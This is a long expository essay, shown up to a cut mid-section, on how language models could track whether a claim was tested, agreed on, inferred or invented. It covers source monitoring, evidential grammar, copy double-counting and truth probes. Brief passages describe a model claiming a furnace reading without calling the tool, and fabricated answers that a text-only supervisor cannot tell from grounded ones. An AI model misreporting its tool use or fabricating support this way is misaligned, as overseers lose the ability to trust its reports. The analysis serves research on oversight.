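# Teaching language models to track whether a belief was tested or only read

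## What a belief can rest on

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Language models now answer factual questions, search documents and operate laboratory software. They can combine a measurement, a textbook consensus, their own inference and an invention in one confident sentence. The evidential status of a claim is what the claim rests on: a test, expert agreement, an inference, or nothing beyond the model's own output. A "belief" here need only mean a claim that the model will state when asked, or act on.

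For example, a system built around a language model could arrive at the claim that solder made of 63% tin and 37% lead melts at 183 °C in five ways, and could word the claim identically each time. It could heat a sample and read a temperature sensor. It could read one laboratory's report of having done so, or find the figure in several handbooks. It could calculate the figure from thermodynamic data on tin and lead. Or it could repeat a number that it wrote an hour earlier with no evidence to support it.

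The usual lists of statuses do not sort these cases well. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) argues that many reliability problems in generated text are problems about source status. It lists five possible sources for a claim: direct input evidence, retrieved documents, parametric memory (what a model can state from its training alone), inference and unsupported generation. This list mixes a claim's evidential status, meaning what supports it, with its provenance, meaning how the system came to hold it. "Retrieved documents" gives only the provenance, since a retrieved document may contain a measurement or a rumour, while "unsupported" gives only the evidential status. It is clearer to ask about the two separately.

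| How the system holds the figure | Provenance | Evidential status |
|---|---|---|
| It melted a sample and read the sensor | Its own observation | A test that the system ran |
| It read one laboratory's report | Supplied text or training text | A test that the laboratory ran |
| It read several handbooks | Supplied text or training text | Expert agreement |
| It calculated the figure | Its own output, from data it had read | An inference |
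| It repeats what it wrote earlier | Its own earlier output | Nothing, unless the earlier text had a basis |

The laboratory report reaches the system by the same route as the handbooks but has different support. It has the same kind of support as the system's own measurement, which arrives by a different route. The last row is qualified because systems often keep notes. If the system wrote down a sensor reading and later reread the note, the figure's provenance is the system's own earlier output, but the figure still rests on a test.

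### How a claim gets into a model

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a very large body of text well. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as sample answers or answers that people have rated. Parametric knowledge is what the finished model can state from its weights, without a document in its input.

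When in use, the model works from a context, which is the text it has received or produced in the current session. As it processes this text, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and search for traces of what the model represents. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the context. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, other software carries it out (a web search, a calculation, a reading from a furnace), and the result is added to the context as text.

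Pretraining on a sentence like "we melted twelve samples and found 183 °C" makes the model more likely to produce those words, just as pretraining on a line from a novel does. The sentence records that someone tested the claim, but the model receives only the written record and took no part in the melting.

A tool call can test a belief. If the software starts a furnace and returns a sensor reading of 183 °C, that number depends on the sample. If the alloy had melted at 190 °C, the reading would have been different. The network still processes the result like any other text, and the wording alone cannot show whether a test produced it. A model could write that the furnace returned 183 °C without having called the furnace, and its text could match a real result character for character. To tell them apart, someone has to check the execution log, which records the tools an agent called and what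 they returned.

Many tool calls are not tests. A web search gives the system something to read, and a calculator gives it an inference. Furnace software in a demonstration mode that always returns 183 °C tests nothing, because no sample could produce a different result.

Software around a model can record some of what a claim rests on. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tags each claim as parametric, retrieved, inferred, or told by the user. The program assigns the tag based on the path it took to the answer, rather than using a classifier to guess it from the wording. But Cochinescu concedes that the boundary between parametric and inferred content is ambiguous. A model that answers "183 °C" from its weights may have reproduced a memorised line or combined several half-remembered facts, and the software takes the same path in both cases.

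### Tests, proofs and copied figures

A claim is tested when somebody has checked it against an outcome that could have contradicted it. A claim with a computer-checked proof is tested in a special sense. A program such as Lean checks every step of the proof against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. This tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but does not check either against the world.

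*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), which concerns what an observer can learn from a model's text alone, distinguishes its theorems from its empirical claims. The theorems, which were checked by the proof assistant Lean, have the form "given these definitions, X follows", while the empirical claims rest on experiments. Lean's checks do not show whether the definitions fit real systems. Similarly, Lean could confirm that a set of thermodynamic equations and constants implies that a solder melts at 183 °C, but it could not detect a mismeasured constant. A proof is enough for a theorem of pure mathematics, because the theorem claims only that a conclusion follows from axioms.

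Expert agreement has a counting problem. Suppose ten handbooks list 183 °C and nine of their editors copied the tenth. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, a design for AI agents that keep memories between sessions, call this false corroboration. They represent the history of every record as a graph, with arrows running from each source to whatever someone derived from it. Tracing the arrows back from a record $u$ leads to its roots $R_u$, the original items that the system's policy accepts as sources. Two records $u$ and $v$ count as independent only if

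$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \quad R_v \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing.$$

Ten handbooks that share one root therefore count as one source. A record with no accepted root corroborates nothing, and this would include a figure that a model recalls from its weights with no trace of where it came from. The definition depends on the quality of the graph, and nobody has such a graph for all of a model's pretraining text. It also misses any dependence that left no record. For example, if two laboratories calibrated their sensors against the same faulty standard and nobody recorded it, their results would have separate roots despite sharing an error.

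### Truth and confidence are separate matters

He and Yu note that even good support for a claim does not imply that it is true, a lack of support does not imply that it is false, and proof of who sent a message does not show that the sender was right. If the true temperature is 183 °C, a laboratory with a badly calibrated sensor may measure 189 °C, a figure that is tested but wrong. A model that makes up the figure 183 °C is correct but has no support for it.

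A model's confidence in a belief does not show whether the belief was tested or only read. A model might assign 95% to one figure because it appears on thousands of web pages, and 95% to another because a sensor has just returned it. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated on both kinds of claim, meaning that its stated confidence matched the share that turn out right, a reader could not tell from the confidence which figure was measured. The difference matters if the sensor proves faulty, because only the measured figure then loses its support. A belief based on a single noisy measurement has also been tested, but may deserve only 60% confidence.

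Cochinescu's program shows this separation in its output. When its confidence is 0.75 or higher, it asserts parametric and retrieved claims outright but hedges claims that it inferred or that the user told it. Below 0.40, it declines to give a parametric or inferred answer and offers a retrieved or user-supplied one with a strong hedge. However, all of the tags record where a claim came from, so the program words a retrieved rumour and a retrieved laboratory report the same way when it holds them with equal confidence.

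### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists have studied how people judge where their memories came from for decades, under the name source monitoring. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the framework in *Source Monitoring*. Its central idea is that a memory typically carries no label giving its origin, as Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry with the same title. A person infers the origin from features that come to mind, such as colours, places, emotions and traces of earlier thinking, and from beliefs about what memories of each kind are usually like. *Monitoring what is real*, a study of errors in such judgments, gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may therefore conclude that it came from the radio.

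Reality monitoring is the special case of telling what one perceived from what one imagined. Johnson and Raye introduced the concept in 1981, and it later became part of the broader framework. On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the mental work that produced them. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, describes a proposed higher-order mechanism that combines the two signals. But the distributions overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

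The same process therefore produces both correct attributions and mistakes. In several of the classic mistakes, a person infers something and later remembers it as testimony. People who heard "the man dropped the delicate glass pitcher on the floor" often remembered hearing that he broke it. People who heard "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" remembered hearing "needle", presumably because they had thought of the word themselves.

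Johnson and Mitchell distinguish fast attributions, based on the general feel of a memory, from slower ones that draw on other facts. For example, a person may vividly remember Frank talking at a party, but reject the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. People tend to make the slower check when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when the possible sources resemble each other, when their attention is divided, or when they have little time or apply a loose standard.

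Researchers have applied the framework to language models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six models on word pairs. It warns that a conversational system that cannot tell its own output from a user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied. *Memory Traces* (Chauvet, 2024) gave a small Mistral model a memory test that psychologists designed for people in 1975, and concluded that such models preserve little information about where a remembered item came from. The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because the study used one small model and sixteen target words, and particularly because the test asked the model to recall words but never to identify their source.

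The analogy with human memory also holds only in part. Chat software usually inserts markers that show which text in the context came from the user and which from the model, but ordinary pretraining attaches no such label to facts in the weights. Vividness can't help a system that has only read to tell a measurement from an opinion, because both reached it as words. Any cue to the difference has to come from the wording or the surrounding text.

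### Languages that mark the source of a statement

Some languages require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. Linguists call the grammatical marking of information source evidentiality, and the markers evidentials. In *Evidentiality*, Aikhenvald (2004) examined grammars of more than 500 languages and found evidentials in about a quarter of the world's languages. In English, phrases such as "they say" and "I guess" are optional. In Tariana, an Arawak language of north-west Amazonia, even "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix that marks whether the speaker saw the event, heard it, assumed it or was told about it (Aikhenvald, 2004).

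Aikhenvald's *Tenets of the 'unseen'* illustrates Tariana's five evidentials with a sentence about an uncle and a fried chicken. A speaker who watches the uncle cook uses the visual form, and one who only smells the cooking uses the nonvisual. A speaker who sees grease on his hands uses the inferred form. One who merely reasons that he can afford chicken and looks well fed uses the assumed form, and one who was told about it uses the reported form. People often have more than one source for the same event, in which case the visual form is preferred, followed by nonvisual, inferred, reported and assumed.

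Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, separates evidentiality from epistemic modality, the grammar of how sure a speaker is, and holds that evidentiality has no direct connection with truth or reliability. A speaker can lie by deliberately choosing the wrong evidential. In practice the two categories sometimes blend. The Estonian reported form carries a hint that the speaker does not vouch for the statement, whereas the reported form in Shipibo-Konibo, a Panoan language, carries no such hint.

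Turkish is a contested case. On the traditional account, *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means that Ahmet saw Ali and the speaker witnessed it. Changing the verb to *görmüş* means that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone. Some linguists doubt that the *gördü* form marks witnessing and treat it as a plain past tense. Karakaş and Şimşek found that Turkish speakers used this form more often for second-hand news when the source was trustworthy.

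Because an evidential is a distinct part of the sentence, a listener can challenge it without disputing the event. Aikhenvald cites an exchange in Wanka Quechua, spoken in Peru, in which one person says they heard that the other entered a house. The accused asks who says so. The accuser answers that many people saw it and switches to the direct evidential.

Evidentials mostly leave out how well a claim is supported. The closest they come to marking expert agreement is a "general knowledge" form, found in a few languages, for what everybody in the community knows. The Tariana system doesn't distinguish a claim that somebody has tested from one that nobody has. Convention also decides which existing category covers a new way of learning something. Tariana speakers treat what they watch on television as seen. Missionaries brought them writing in the early 1960s. Tariana speakers put what they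 have read in the assumed form, as generally available knowledge, but Shipibo-Konibo speakers prefer the reported form. By the Tariana convention, someone who had read the solder's melting point in the laboratory's report and someone who had looked it up in a handbook would state it with the same suffix.

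## Theoretical limits on learning evidential status from text

Pretraining text rarely contains evidential markers like those of Tariana, so a model has to infer evidential status from other cues. Four arguments suggest that training and supervising a model only through text does little to reward doing this well, or provides too little information for it.

### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining minimises a loss. For a text made of the pieces $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

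$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The training loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. The formula has no term for how the author knew what they wrote. Suppose a metallurgist who melted a sample and a blogger who guessed both write that a solder melts at 183 °C. If their documents match word for word, training the same model on either one changes its weights in the same way.

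Documents by people who tested a claim usually differ from documents by people who only read it, and then tracking the source can lower a model's loss. Suppose half the documents that state a melting point come from people who measured it. Of these, 80% go on to give a margin of error, compared with 10% of the others. A model that ignores the source can do no better than assign a 45% probability to a margin of error, for an average loss of 0.99 bits. A model that can infer the source from the earlier text assigns 80% or 10% as appropriate, which reduces the average loss to about 0.6 bits. This advantage disappears if both kinds of document continue in the same way, or if nothing earlier in the text indicates the source.

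In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a similar mechanism for truth. They trained a very small network on data in which true statements appeared together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period it learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of later text. They also found evidence of the pattern in pretrained language models.

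Training should also teach a model to recognise the style of someone reporting a measurement, but this is knowledge about the author of the document it is currently reading. When the model learns that a melting point is 183 °C, the loss does not directly reward it for also storing which documents supplied the figure. If a user later asks for the melting point in a single line, the model has no surrounding document from which to infer the figure's evidential status. It could still guess from the type of claim, since people generally measure melting points.

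### Conditioning and intervening

Inferring what an author knew helps a model predict other people's text. It causes trouble when the model is itself the author, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explained in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The prize is in box $\theta$, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results but not $\theta$.

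If the model sees the expert open box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there. Writing $a$ for the choice, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

Now the model has to choose a box without access to $\theta$, so it gives each box a probability of 0.5 and happens to pick box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, the same formula raises the probability it assigns to a prize in box 1 from 0.5 to 1, even though the pick was random. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned a probability of 1 to a prize there instead.

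The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a=1)$. This means that something unrelated to $\theta$ set the choice. The model had a 0.5 chance of picking box 1 wherever the prize was, so

$$P(\theta=1 \mid \text{do}(a=1)) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5.$$

When an agent picks a box, the choice cancels out of the update and leaves the agent's belief about what is inside unchanged. Looking inside the box is an observation, and can properly move that belief to 1 or 0. An agent can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

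Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. They ran each method three times for twenty rounds. In one run that conditioned on past choices, the model played a poor machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. In another, it settled mostly on a different poor machine. In all three runs that treated past choices as interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

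In a language model the actions are words, and $\theta$ stands for whatever the human authors knew and the model does not. Suppose a user writes $u$, the model replies with $r$ and the user then writes $v$. Conditioning on all three gives

$$P(\theta \mid u,r,v) \propto P(\theta)\,P(u \mid \theta)\,P(r \mid \theta,u)\,P(v \mid \theta,u,r).$$

Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the reply as an intervention, which removes the factor $P(r \mid \theta,u)$. This factor treats the model's own words as evidence of what an informed author knew. For example, a person who writes "we measured 189 °C" has probably seen a sensor reading. A model that invents the sentence and then conditions on it will continue as though the reading existed, perhaps adding a sample size and a margin of error. If its output later enters a training corpus, training on that corpus will reinforce the invention.

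The error can occur only if a hidden variable influenced the people who wrote the training data. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) also identifies this condition. If other text in the context reveals that variable, conditioning and intervening give nearly the same answer. The direction of cause and effect also matters, because a model that writes "the meeting is at three" in a calendar it controls may make the sentence true, and can then rely on it.

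Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that removes the error. The model chooses first, the expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position, and the loss depends on the probability the model had given to the expert's choice. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes as they happen. Learning the same behaviour from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations was an open problem when they wrote.

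A model can only treat its own words differently if it can recognise them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this by measuring entropy, or how widely a model spreads its predictions over possible next words. A pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model had nearly the same entropy on text from its fine-tuned version as on text from other models. The fine-tuned version had clearly lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text, as did four other fine-tuned models. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters.

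Fine-tuning can therefore give a model part of what it needs for the correct calculation. But low entropy only means that the model's predictions of what comes next are more certain, and they would also be more certain if the model wrongly treated its own inventions as evidence. The experiment did not test whether models discount their own statements as evidence about the world.

A model's claim can also come back to it through someone else, as when a user repeats a figure the model gave earlier. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a method for training models to keep their beliefs stable when their own predictions come back this way, while still responding to new evidence. In a simulation of such feedback, the method reduced how much the feedback amplified the model's predictions.

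### Counting copied reports

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a report of it is three times as likely if it is true. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 3. Three of them give

$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27 \text{ to } 1,$$

or a probability of about 96%. If two of the reports are exact copies of the other, they would exist whether or not the claim was true. They multiply the odds by 1, which leaves 3 to 1, or 75%.

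The three texts can be identical in both cases. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. For two agreeing reports that are each 70% reliable, the correct probabilities are 70% and about 84.5%, so any single answer is off by at least 7 points in one case. In the three-report example above, the gap between 75% and 96% makes the unavoidable error almost 11 points. A reader who knows how common copying is can choose a compromise that is right on average, but still cannot tell which case they are in.

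Pretraining does not push a model to make this correction. When thousands of websites copy a sentence, it becomes more likely to appear in the next document, so a good predictor should give it a higher probability. The error is treating that probability as evidence for the claim.

Counting every source exactly once is also wrong, because two people who read the same furnace log may each notice something different. In Bara's model, a shared source has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and each of $m$ readers adds an independent error with variance $\nu^2$. The precision of their combined reports is

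$$J_m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m}.$$

Reading errors average out with more readers, but the precision can never exceed $1/\sigma^2$, the value for a perfect reading of the source.

Bara then had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from a memo, and used two formulas to combine repeated estimates from the same memo. The formula that treated the estimates as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32. Coverage for the formula that allowed for the shared memo stayed between 85% and 94%. When each of 16 estimates came from a separate memo, coverage was 93% for both formulas.

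Some models count copies of a report as independent confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false claims about invented people. Going from one report to three identical reprints raised acceptance from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% in phi4, two small models. A note that the reprints came from one wire story did not significantly change either figure. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims.

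Newer models can combine reports almost perfectly if they are told how strongly the reports depend on each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones. When verbal descriptions replaced the figures for dependence, the two stronger models matched the exact answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases. These misses need not be reasoning errors, since the exact answer used numbers that the models no longer had.

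Dependence between sources can also be harder to spot than when one reprints another. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines clinical papers that differ in wording and content but derive from the same trial. Bara points out that a model asked to paraphrase a report may correct it from parametric knowledge. If it does, the paraphrase contains evidence that the original did not.

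### What a supervisor can reward from text alone

Developers could try to teach evidential status after pretraining by rewarding models for grounded answers and for admitting ignorance. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand prove two results about when this must fail.

The first concerns a model whose answer depends only on the question. They call it honest if it gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when one exists, and abstains with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when none does. Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. In one possible world the study exists, and in another it does not. The model receives the same question in both, so its probabilities are the same in both. To be honest in both worlds it would need

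$$P(\text{correct answer}) + P(\text{abstain}) \geq 2(1-\varepsilon),$$

which is more than 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. No such model can exist.

This proof assumes the same model in the world with the study and the world without it. But if the study exists, it might be in the training text, and the model would then have different weights. The result therefore applies most clearly where the training text would have been the same either way, for example if the study came out after training. Mason and Anand say the result still holds if the system retrieves documents internally but shows only text. The proof does not support this, because the retrieved documents can differ between the two worlds, and the next step in the paper allows for models that use them.

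The second result covers such models. A supervisor can check some answers, but checking others takes more resources than it has. For an answer it cannot check, the supervisor sees the same question and the same text whether the answer is grounded or fabricated. The reward must then be the same in both cases, so according to the proof, training cannot teach the model to give the answer when it is grounded and abstain when it would be fabricated. Adding more judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

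The result rests on the strong assumption that the change to the model's weights depends only on what the supervisor observed. In ordinary training, the change also depends on the model's input. A model that retrieved the study and one that found nothing have different contexts, so equal rewards need not produce equal changes. The proof also considers the uncheckable answer in isolation, so the theorem does not rule out that rewarding honesty on easily checked questions also makes a model honest on ones that are hard to check. Mason and Anand limit their claims to supervision of deployed systems, since people who prepare training data can spend longer on each example and can use questions with known answers.

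A narrower but still important limit remains. If a supervisor cannot tell a real furnace reading from an invented one, the reward for that answer cannot favour the real one.

Mason and Anand also report an experiment on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They asked the models how confident they were in answers to questions about common facts, strange but true facts, invented people and events, and things nobody could know. They scored the replies by AUC, the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. The four models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, where guessing gives 0.5. They tended to be more confident when they were wrong, and were most confident about plausible inventions.

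There are good reasons not to generalise from this result. The paper describes it in prose, without a table of each model's scores or the number of questions behind them. The wrong answers came largely from questions designed to make models invent answers, so the scores may reflect the type of question as much as the models' awareness of their errors. The paper's tests of five further models, with up to 671 billion parameters, measured only entropy, not stated confidence. The experiment also does not show what happens when developers train stated confidence against outcomes.

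The experiment also does not illustrate the theorems, which concern answers that look identical. The answers in the experiment differed in a way that was detectable from the text alone. The models' confidence ratings were consistently inverted but still informative, so a supervisor who reversed them would score between 0.64 and 0.72.

### Which assumptions tools, logs and activations remove

The assumption that a model's answer depends only on the question no longer holds when the model can use tools. A search that finds no study by Dr. Yamamoto gives the model a reason to abstain, and a furnace reading is an observation it can safely condition on. A supervisor with the same tools can also check more answers within the budget. But a search engine may return ten copies of one error, so some memory systems store a graph of where each claim came from.

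With an execution log, the supervisor no longer sees only text, so a reward can favour a system that actually called the furnace. The log also separates what the model wrote from what the tool returned, as the correct calculation in the two-box example requires. The log has to come from the software that runs the tools, because a log written by the model would be more text of the same kind. It cannot help with an answer that the model gave from its weights without calling a tool.

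Access to activations, or to the probabilities behind each word, also gives the supervisor more information than text alone. It helps only if the model's internal state differs between grounded and fabricated answers. Mason and Anand found that entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.757, but the relationship reversed for citations, because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones. Activations may contain information beyond the model's confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, tried to read the quality of predictions from activations in 13 models. Correcting for the model's confidence and the overall size of the activations removed 57.7% of the signal on average.

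## Probes for truth, common belief and memory

Researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers, to read properties from a model's activations. The probes in this section are meant to identify whether a statement is true, what people in a past era believed, and whether an answer came from memory or from a document. None is meant to separate tested claims from claims that people merely agree on, but they show which related distinctions researchers can read from activations. These studies use open models because outsiders can record a model's activations only if its developer has published the weights.

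### How to build a linear probe

The method starts with true and false statements that share a template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Only the names vary, so a probe has few differences other than truth to pick up. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of this kind about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and ran them through Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

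The next step is to choose which token and layer to read activations from. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own activations for every token. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacements at the end of the sentence moved the answer towards "TRUE", so they read activations at the closing full stop. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used layer 15.

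Let $\mu^+$ be the average activation for the true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for the false ones. The truth direction is the difference between these means, and the probe scores a new activation $x$ by how far it lies along that direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T} x).$$

Here $x$ is the activation minus the overall average, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two. If true statements average (3, 2) and equally many false ones average (1, 2), then $\theta$ is (2, 0), and only the first number affects the score. For a new statement at (2.5, 5), subtracting the overall average of (2, 2) gives (0.5, 3), so the score is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73.

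When the test statements come from the same set as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark use $\sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$ instead. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among statements with the same truth value. Its inverse reduces the influence of variation unrelated to truth.

The more demanding test applies probes to a topic they were not trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words.

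A probe might pass this test by detecting likely text instead of true text. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. This probe did well on simple statements about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide (a correlation of 0.95). On other sets it did worse than chance, especially where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. Negation can make them less likely, as when the 70-billion-parameter model was given "The city of Paris is not in" and assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. The truth probes must therefore detect something besides likelihood.

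Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from related properties, such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because their statements are simple and uncontroversial. For example, the statement "Solder containing 63% tin melts at 183 °C" is true, widely printed and easy to check, so a probe that gives it a high score could be responding to any of the three.

### Statements that people once believed

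One way to separate truth from belief is to use statements that people used to believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses such statements for 15 characters: ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false today but which the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. It also wrote 120 "era-false" statements on related topics, which are false today and which the character would also have rejected.

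The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with a partial replication on Qwen 3 8B. The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. Logistic regression searches for the direction that best separates the two groups instead of subtracting their means.

A second probe separated era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 between them (1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are at right angles). The truth probe also did not score false statements higher if they had been accepted in the past. Its average score was −1.10 for era-believed statements and −0.97 for era-false ones, compared with +0.41 for statements that are true today and that the character would have accepted.

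This is good evidence that the truth probe does not simply detect whether some community once believed a claim, but weaker evidence that the model represents "widely believed" as a separate property. The prompt for era-believed statements asked for superseded theories and misconceptions of the time, while the prompt for era-false statements asked for fabricated historical events, among other things. The second probe may therefore have separated the two sets partly by subject matter or wording.

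Past belief also differs from present belief. A model has read many modern texts that describe the aether as a discarded theory, and the study's labels define "true" by modern scientific and historical consensus. The result therefore does not separate truth from what experts now agree on. Separating them would require statements on which the two differ, such as a report of a recent measurement that contradicts every handbook.

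### What changes when a model plays a character

Sturgeon and colleagues mainly studied whether a model that plays Darwin also comes to represent Darwin's beliefs as true. A prompt describing the character made Llama identify itself as that character every time, and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers did so 98.4% of the time. They compared these methods with Open Character Training, a more thorough procedure that trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on its own self-descriptions in that role. They also included emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, in this case bad medical advice.

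They rescaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, and measured how far false statements moved on this scale. They also wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they tested whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering another question. Both behavioural tests came from earlier work on facts implanted by fine-tuning.

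| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern statements that people believed in a particular era. In the last row, the probe result is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the behavioural results cover 13 kinds of false statement.

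Ordinary role-play changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's reading. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model defended 65% of statements that were true and accepted in the character's era, but only 14% of falsehoods believed in that era. It often withdrew a falsehood while staying in character. The probe's scores also predicted some of this behaviour. Models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

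The +0.12 figure for Open Character Training is ambiguous, because the paper presents it first as how far era-believed statements moved, and later as how far they moved relative to era-false ones. The figure also comes from layer 30. The truth probe was trained on plain text, and when Sturgeon and colleagues applied it to statements in a chat format, it fell to chance in Llama's layers 24 to 30. At layer 56 the probe had an AUC of 0.92 on the same check, and the relative movement was +0.20. The rise after character training is probably real, but its size depends on the layer at which it is measured.

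Sturgeon and colleagues add that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also note that it was trained on plain facts and may pick up a different property in superseded theories, which are falsehoods that sound plausible.

### Fiction and invented names

A claim can also be familiar without anyone believing it. Many people know that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean and that it is a cartoon town. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements from fiction with statements about invented entities, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They tested 21 models on cities, medical treatments and word definitions.

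They first trained a probe to separate real truths from everything else. They then retrained it with either the fictional or the invented statements relabelled as true, and counted how many real truths it stopped classifying as true. If $B$ is the set of truths that the original probe recognised and $R$ the part of it that the retrained probe rejected, the retraction rate is

$$\rho = \frac{|R|}{|B|}.$$

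The median rate stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for word definitions. True statements apparently occupy a region stable enough that redrawing the boundary to include fictional or invented statements hardly affects them. Invented statements often caused more retractions than fictional ones, but the comparison is uneven because the city data contained 700 fictional statements and 1,752 of one type of invented statement. Relabelling the larger set could shift the probe more.

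Prompting had much larger effects. Dies and colleagues placed 100 fictional or invented statements before a question about a true statement, and asked the model to choose between "true", "false" and "neither". With invented statements about cities, the typical model retracted just over half of the true statements it had previously accepted. With fictional statements, it retracted 27%, or 17% if all the fictional statements were correct within their fictional worlds. Each case used the same number of statements, so quantity cannot explain the difference.

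Familiarity therefore seems to matter separately from truth, at least for how a model answers. But Dies and colleagues could not inspect the pretraining data, so they inferred familiarity from how they had built the statements and from the probabilities the models assigned to the words in them. The prompted result also may not reflect a change in what the model represents as true. After reading 100 statements about places that do not exist, a model may choose "neither" because it treats the whole list as invented.

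### Recalling an answer or reading it

The probes so far concern the claim itself. A probe for provenance has to detect how the model arrived at an answer, so researchers need training examples where they already know this. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, made such examples from Wikipedia by leaving each model only one way to answer.

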